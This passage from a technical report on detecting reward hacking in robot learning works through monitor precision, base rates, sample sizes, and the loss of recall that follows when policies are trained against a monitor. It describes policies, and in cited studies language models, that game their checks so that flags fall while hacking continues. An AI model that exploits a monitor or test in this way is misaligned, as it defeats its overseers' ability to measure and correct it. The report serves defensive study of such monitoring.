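Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of rollouts is hacked, the recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Perfect recall would raise precision to only 29%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. For a rare hack, reducing false alarms is therefore usually better than improving recall.

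This is the main reason to treat flags as prompts for review. Watching 670 clips at 30 seconds each takes less than six hours, whereas watching all 10,000 would take more than 80. A second automatic check could shorten the list. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first and made its errors independently, it would keep 162 of the 180 hacks and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two checks together would catch 81% of all hacks, down from 90% with the first check alone.

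Rates are more forgiving than individual verdicts. Writing $q$ for the share of rollouts flagged, the team can estimate the share hacked as

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If a monitor catches 90% of hacked rollouts, has a 5% false-alarm rate and flags 6.7% of all rollouts, the estimated share of hacked rollouts is (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%. When hacks are rare, this estimate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.8%.

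Comparing flag rates before and after training avoids much of this problem. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, false alarms cancel out, and a rise of 8.5 points in the flag rate means a rise of 10 points in hacking. But training can change the false-alarm rate, as the control runs in the drawer experiment suggest, so the comparison is safer with a control policy.

### A detector tested in 15 environments

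Published figures for detectors depend on the share of hacks in the test set. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported 78.4% precision (the share of flags that are correct) and 81.7% recall across 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated walking or running robots, three grid mazes and three tasks built to provoke hacking.

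Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and judged 21.3% of those they labelled to be hacked. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the other 13,091 episodes, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacked if at least three of their own six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and base the precision and recall on the expert labels alone.

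The experts' labels depended on a *true objective* that a panel had agreed for each environment. For the simulated robots, that objective included energy efficiency, so a robot that ran quickly but wastefully might count as hacking under this definition and as a success under another.

The two figures may also be somewhat optimistic. Shihab and colleagues chose the detectors' thresholds by cross-validation on the expert-labelled episodes. They describe holding out some combinations of environment and algorithm for testing, yet they report results for all 2,156 episodes. They also say they trained one rival method on 2,156 "non-hacking" episodes, but that is the size of the full labelled set, and the experts had judged a fifth of those episodes to be hacked.

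The base rate is the larger difficulty in reusing these figures. Hacked episodes made up 21.3% of the total, so the detectors' 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 6.1%. If only 2% of episodes were hacked, the same detectors' precision would drop to about 21%. Shihab and colleagues describe a stricter setting with 85% to 90% precision and 65% to 70% recall, but at a 2% base rate only about a third of its flags would be correct.

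One detector compares the training reward with the true objective, and another looks for a falling correlation between the two, so this is not an external monitor either. Removing either of these detectors lowered the combined score more than removing any of the other four.

A substantial revision in January 2026 retitled the paper *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new version introduces the Evaluator Stress Test and also covers language models that exploit weaknesses in their evaluators. The 78.4% and 81.7% figures come from the 2025 version, where they describe the six detectors working together, so anyone quoting them should name the version.

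### When the monitor flags nothing

Suppose a monitor checks 300 rollouts and flags none. If a share $p$ of the policy's rollouts is hacked and the monitor's recall is $r$, the chance of this is at most $(1-pr)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest hacking rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For $n$ rollouts,

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{r}\approx\frac{3}{nr}$$

With perfect recall, 300 rollouts without a flag put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of rollouts that involve hacking. The limit rises to about 2% with 50% recall and about 10% with 10% recall. If the monitor cannot detect the hack at all, no number of rollouts gives any limit.

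The team therefore needs to estimate recall, which it can do by staging hacks and running the monitor on them. A monitor that catches all of ten staged hacks could still have a recall as low as 74% at the same confidence. The estimate also applies only to hacks like the staged ones, so recall on hacks that nobody has thought of remains unknown.

An empty list of flags can also mean the monitor is broken. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 300 honest rollouts should produce about 15 flags, so getting none would suggest a fault such as an empty contact log. Bora makes a similar argument about the gate that let the humanoid advance seven times without lifting its leg. A gate that always passes gives no information about the skill it is supposed to test, so Bora recommends counting refusals and treating a gate that has never refused as unvalidated. The equivalent for a monitor is to include a few known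 hacks in every batch.

### How many trials and training runs

Confirming an increase in hacking often takes more trials than people expect, and each trial on a real robot takes time. Before the 120-round hardware test, Luo and colleagues ran a smaller one from the second starting policy, with 40 trials per policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point fall to a 33.5-point rise, which includes no change. In the larger test, which began from the first starting policy, the rise was similar (15.8 points), but the interval was narrower, from 6.6 to 25.8 points.

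A rough formula for the half-width of such an interval, with $n$ trials of each policy and failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If two policies have rates of 22.5% and 37.5%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points with 40 trials of each policy and 11 points with 120. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22.5% to 37.5%, a team needs about 140 trials of each policy. For a rise of only 5 points it needs nearly 1,200, which few teams would attempt on hardware.

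Even 120 trials left one of the main hardware results uncertain. Success rose 6.7 points after Robometer training, but the interval of −2.5 to 15.9 points includes zero.

Running the policies in matched rounds makes better use of the trials. In 26 rounds only the Robometer policy had a wrong-drawer failure, and in 9 rounds only the control policy did. If the two were equally prone to this failure, each of those 35 rounds would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

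Running more trials of one trained policy gives information only about that policy. Repeating the training from the same starting point can produce a different policy, so testing a claim about a reward also requires several training runs. In simulation, all five Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures more than any of the five control runs did. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two separate the runs this cleanly, which gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008.

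With three runs of each kind, there are only 20 ways to split the six policies into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1. On the real arm, the three Robometer policies each had 9 to 11 wrong-drawer failures in 40 trials, while the three control policies each had 3 to 5. These ranges don't overlap, so the p-value is already at its minimum, and more trials of the same six policies would not lower it. A fourth run of each kind could lower it to 0.03.

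### A push test that more robots could not fix

Extra trials also do not help if the test samples the wrong situations. To measure how well the simulated humanoid kept its balance, Bora started many copies at the same moment, pushed them all at once after a fixed time and counted the falls. A push that changed the robot's speed by 0.5 m/s toppled 88% of the copies, while a 2.0 m/s push from the same side toppled only 50%.

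How easily a walking robot falls depends on where it is in its stride when it is pushed. The copies had started together, so they were all pushed at the same point in the stride. The test therefore measured the fall rate at that point, not the average over the whole stride that it was meant to estimate. At a single point, a stronger push does not necessarily cause more falls. Testing more robots the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

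Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window. With 32 robots and pushes from four directions, the share that fell was:

| Push | Walking | Standing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now caused more falls, and a large difference between pushes from the left and from the right disappeared.

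The one-second window removes most of the bias, but perhaps not all of it. If a stride lasts 0.8 seconds, the window covers one full stride and a quarter of the next, so points in that quarter are twice as likely to receive a push as the others. A window lasting several strides, or a whole number of strides, would spread the pushes more evenly.

The same mistake could affect the calculation for 300 rollouts without a flag, which treats the rollouts as independent samples of the situations that matter. If the cube starts in the same place every time, the rollouts provide little evidence about a hack that works only from another position.

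Bora found another error in how the test combined its results. The script looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so it reported no falls even though 38% of robots fell when pushed in another direction. A claim that a robot survives pushes from every side has to be based on the result for its worst side. A monitor's false-alarm rate should likewise be reported for its worst task, because a rate of 5% over ten tasks could consist of 50% on one task and none on the other nine.

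## What happens when training or selection uses the monitor

Developers who trust a monitor will want to act on its flags. They can do so by three routes:

- *Penalty*: the training program subtracts something from the reward of every flagged rollout. Some systems go further and reward the policy for satisfying the rule. In their survey, Wan and colleagues describe one called TGPO, which splits a rule in signal temporal logic into subgoals and standing constraints and builds a staged reward from them.
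- *Filter*: the developers train without the monitor, then keep the checkpoint with the fewest flags. They can also filter individual rollouts. MimicGen, for example, turns a few human demonstrations into thousands of simulated trials and keeps only those that pass the task's success check as training data.
- *Feedback*: a person or a language model looks at the flags and rewrites the reward, and training starts again.

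Using the monitor in training or selection can produce a better policy, but it also means the developers are optimising partly for the monitor's output. If the flag rate later falls, the policy may be hacking less, or the monitor may be missing more of the hacking.

### A penalty that lowers flags but not hacking

In this invented example, 50% of a policy's rollouts fail without hacking and earn a reward of 0. Another 20% succeed and 30% are hacks, and both groups earn 1. The monitor detects one kind of hack, which makes up 20% of all rollouts, and always misses another kind, which makes up 10%. The developers subtract 1 from the reward of every flagged rollout.

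The reweighting rule that explained the drawer results predicts the effect. It multiplies each outcome's share by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a constant often called the temperature, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. With a temperature of 0.5, a reward of 1 gives a weight of $e^2$, or 7.39.

| Outcome | Initial share | Reward after penalty | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
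|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 20% | 1 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 51% |
| Honest failure | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 17% |
| Detected hack | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 7% |
| Missed hack | 10% | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 25% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **2.917** | **100%** |

With the penalty, the share of rollouts flagged falls from 20% to 7%, while hacking rises from 30% to 32%. Someone who looked only at the flags would conclude that the penalty had removed about two thirds of the hacking.

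The penalty still does some good. Without it, all the hacks would keep their reward of 1, and the same calculation gives 53% hacks and only 35% successes. The damage is to the monitor, whose recall falls from 67% to 21%. In general, if a monitor starts with recall $r_0$ and the penalty is $c$, its recall after training is

$$\frac{r_0}{r_0+(1-r_0)\,e^{c/\beta}}$$

A larger penalty lowers recall further but doesn't eliminate hacking. Missed hacks earn the same reward as successes, so their ratio stays where it started, at one missed hack for every two successes. Even with an unlimited penalty, 27% of rollouts would still be hacked, and the monitor would flag nothing.

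If the monitor wrongly flags an acceptable way of doing the task, training against the monitor also makes that way less common, so the monitor's false-alarm rate appears to improve.

Actual training can also produce new hacks, which this calculation leaves out, and the penalty discourages only the ones the monitor detects.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Selection applies the same pressure, but more weakly. Suppose that a policy's checkpoints have flag rates that follow a normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ of 20% and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 percentage points. Choosing the lowest of $N$ gives an average flag rate of $\mu-e_N\sigma$, where $e_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 checkpoints and 2.51 for 100. Weighting the checkpoints exponentially against their flag rates, with temperature $\beta$, would give an average of $\mu-\sigma^2/\beta$. The two are equal when

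$$\beta=\frac{\sigma}{e_N}$$

Choosing from more checkpoints therefore acts like lowering the temperature, but the effect grows slowly. The best of 10 checkpoints has an average flag rate of 15.4% and the best of 100 has 12.5%. Reaching the 7% that the penalty produced would take roughly 100,000 checkpoints.

If detected and missed hacks vary independently between checkpoints, choosing the checkpoint with the fewest detected hacks out of 10 leaves missed hacks at 10% on average. Total hacking falls from 30% to about 25%, and the monitor's recall falls only from 67% to 61%. The result is worse if checkpoints with fewer detected hacks tend to have more missed ones.

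Selection is also weaker than a training penalty because it passes on less information from the monitor. Choosing one of 40 checkpoints conveys about as much information as five or six yes-or-no answers. A penalty gives the training program one yes-or-no answer per rollout, and a drawer training run had 5,040 rollouts.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post, uses an analogy to distinguish validating against a detector from training against one. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. If a poster on the previous street corner offers a million pounds for the translation, people who speak no French will arrive with the answer. Training against a detector is like putting up the poster, because it rewards the policy for passing whether or not it has the quality the detector is meant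 to find.

The post also says that selection does little when good candidates are rare and the detector is poor. If 1% of candidates are acceptable and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, only about 2% of those that pass are acceptable.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured flag rate also favours checkpoints that were lucky in evaluation. If the true flag rate is 20%, a rate measured over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Among ten checkpoints with that same true rate, the lowest measured rate would average about 14%. Developers should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new rollouts. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the policy from the last training round, whatever the earlier evaluations had found.

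Filtering rollouts can have worse effects than filtering checkpoints. If the developers in the example kept only rollouts that earned credit and raised no flag, the remaining data would contain two successes for every missed hack. A policy that copied this data perfectly would hack in a third of its rollouts, slightly more than before, and the monitor would flag none of them.

### Feedback to the reward's author

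When a person rewrites the reward after seeing a monitor's flags, the monitor's verdicts lead to the new reward even though they never enter the reward calculation. In Text2Reward, another system in the survey by Wan and colleagues, a language model writes reward code and revises it in response to human comments. If those comments come from a monitor's findings, each round involves selection and then a new search aimed at whatever the monitor found.

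Choosing the best of 10 rewards takes about 3.3 yes-or-no answers, so 20 rounds of selection take about 66, all from the same monitor.

The effect also depends on what the reward's author learns. Recordings of a robot opening the wrong drawer show what went wrong, but the author must still decide how to prevent it. An author who sees the monitor's code may instead copy its 20 mm limit into the new reward. The monitor can then no longer test whether 20 mm was a sensible limit, because the reward assumes the same limit.

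### The case for using the monitor anyway

Leaving a good monitor out of training may let the policy keep a hack that a penalty would have removed. The penalty failed in the example because the monitor always missed the same kind of hack. Suppose it had instead missed a random third of all hacks. Its recall would still start at 67%, but every hack would incur two thirds of the full penalty on average, and the policy could not influence which ones the monitor missed.

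| Penalty | Flags, if misses are systematic | Hacks, if misses are systematic | Flags, if misses are random | Hacks, if misses are random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35% | 53% | 35% | 53% |
| 1 | 7% | 32% | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 1.3% | 2% |

With random misses, a large enough penalty nearly eliminates hacking, and the monitor's recall stays at 67% throughout.

This has some experimental support, though from text rather than robots. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on coding problems. They found that simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate matched or outperformed realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

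This result gives little support for training with a rule that reads exact simulator state, because such a rule gives identical traces identical verdicts and its misses are therefore systematic. A better argument for using such rules in training is that a robot that satisfies every condition of the brick rule has physically done nearly all of the task. If the monitor in the example missed 1% of rollouts instead of 10%, with the total share of hacks still 30%, a penalty of 3 would leave about 4% of rollouts hacked.

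This argument depends on the simulator's physics. The faulty bell checker relied on a physics engine that reported contact between bodies 2 cm apart. With such an engine, a policy can easily satisfy a contact rule without touching anything.

The drawer experiment provides evidence from a robot task, although the check was the learned success classifier mentioned earlier, not a contact rule. The classifier was trained on 384 rollouts, some of them from policies already trained on a learned reward, so its data included behaviour that such training produces. Starting from the second policy, Luo and colleagues used Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward.

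| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |

The classifier alone did as well as its product with Robometer, so Robometer contributed nothing measurable. These results are credible because Luo and colleagues measured outcomes from the simulator's drawer positions, which neither reward took as input. If they had also used the classifier to count successes, the comparison would have shown little.

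A check can also block an action before the robot carries it out. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer for a simulated arm that works beside a person. The layer allows an action only if the arm could stop completely before the person could come within its range, and otherwise stops the arm. It stayed on throughout training and improved the learned policy, because collisions no longer cut rollouts short. A policy cannot gain reward from a violation that the layer prevents, but the layer needs a condition that a program can test in advance, and few reward hacks can be described that way.

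### Calibration after training on a detector

As Wan and colleagues explain, a policy trained against a detector produces more rollouts that the detector scores wrongly, so the detector's original calibration no longer applies. Filtering rollouts by the detector's score has a similar effect. They argue from the statistical assumptions, not from measurements, that calibrated failure detection works for a frozen policy but weakens for one trained against the detector.

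Training can also invalidate other corrections. SureSim estimates a policy's real success rate by running many simulated trials and adding the average difference between simulated and real results, measured in a few paired trials. The SureSim tests used one frozen policy. If training changed how the policy behaved, the difference would have to be measured again.

Some methods recalibrate continuously as new outcomes arrive, but their guarantee holds only in the long run, not for any fixed number of rollouts. Recalibrating the false-alarm rate also would not restore lost recall. In the penalty example, the monitor never flags a success, so its false-alarm rate is zero both before and after training.

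The classifier's calibration shifted in Luo and colleagues' results, although they did not set out to test it. Before the policy trained on the classifier alone, the classifier's average estimated probability of success was 12%, while the true success rate was 23%. Afterwards, the average estimate was about 46% and the true rate was 39%. The classifier went from underestimating success to overestimating it, even though the policy had improved and opened the wrong drawer no more often than before.

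### Scoring each checkpoint twice

Wan and colleagues propose a test for this kind of drift. At each checkpoint, the developers take the rollouts that passed the training check, score them with a panel of checks that the policy has never trained on, and report the fraction that the panel rejects. The panel should accept these rollouts if the policy has genuinely improved, and reject them if it has only learned to satisfy the training check.

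When Wan and colleagues wrote their survey in 2026, they knew of no shared benchmark that measured how far robot policies could exploit different checks. The drawer data allow a rough comparison of this kind, though not checkpoint by checkpoint. The success threshold in Robometer's published recipe would have passed about 2,500 of 4,464 stored drawer rollouts. A check based on the simulator's drawer positions would have rejected 41% of those passing rollouts.

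The rejected fraction can be misleading on its own. In the penalty example, the rollouts that earn the full reward are successes and missed hacks. Training increased both by the same factor, so a perfect panel would reject a third of these rollouts before training and a third afterwards. However, the rejected rollouts rise from 10% to 25% of all rollouts. Developers should report both figures.

Comparing the training check's measured gain with the panel's has a similar weakness if the panel counts only successes. After eight training runs on Robometer, its average score had risen by 0.124, equivalent to 12.4 percentage points of estimated success. The true success rate rose by 10.0 points, so the panel would have confirmed about 80% of the gain but missed a 10.2-point rise in wrong-drawer failures in the same runs. A panel therefore has to count the unwanted behaviour too.

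A policy can still be hacking when the training monitor gives it a low score. In an experiment on text, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) found that runs with the same settings but different random seeds ended with a median monitor score of zero, while the share of hacked answers ranged from 9% to 93%.

### Dividing checks between training and audit

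*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier forum post, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held back, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. For robots, it is usually better to train on every requirement and audit each one with a different measurement. Training on some requirements and auditing the rest would be the simplest way to apply the argument, but training does not push a policy to meet a requirement that its reward omits.

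For the brick task, the division could look like this:

| Requirement | Measurement used in training | Measurement kept for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The robot grips the brick | Force from each finger | Whether the brick keeps a fixed position relative to the hand during the lift |
| The brick rests on the lower one | Contact between the bricks and none with the fingers | Whether it stays there when the simulator restarts from that state with a small push |
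| The robot picks the right brick | The brick's name in the simulator | A person's reading of its colour in a picture |

A second rule that checks the same finger forces against a limit of 1.2 newtons instead of 1 would be a poor audit, because it would miss most of the hacks that the first rule misses.

The best candidates for use in training are checks that are hard to satisfy without doing the task. Developers should first measure how often these checks raise false alarms on trusted rollouts. They should also train a comparison policy without the penalty, to see whether the penalty reduced the hacking found by the audit and not just the behaviour the checks flag.

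Developers can also undermine the panel by watching its results during training and stopping at the best checkpoint. The panel has then helped select the policy, so its results are no longer an independent test. Developers should therefore score the stored rollouts only after choosing the final policy, and replace any check whose results lead them to change the reward.

Someone should watch a random sample of the rollouts that earned credit and raised no flags, because when training penalises flagged rollouts, the hacks the monitor misses end up in this group. In the penalty example, a third of these rollouts are hacks after training, so a reviewer who watched ten would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one hack.
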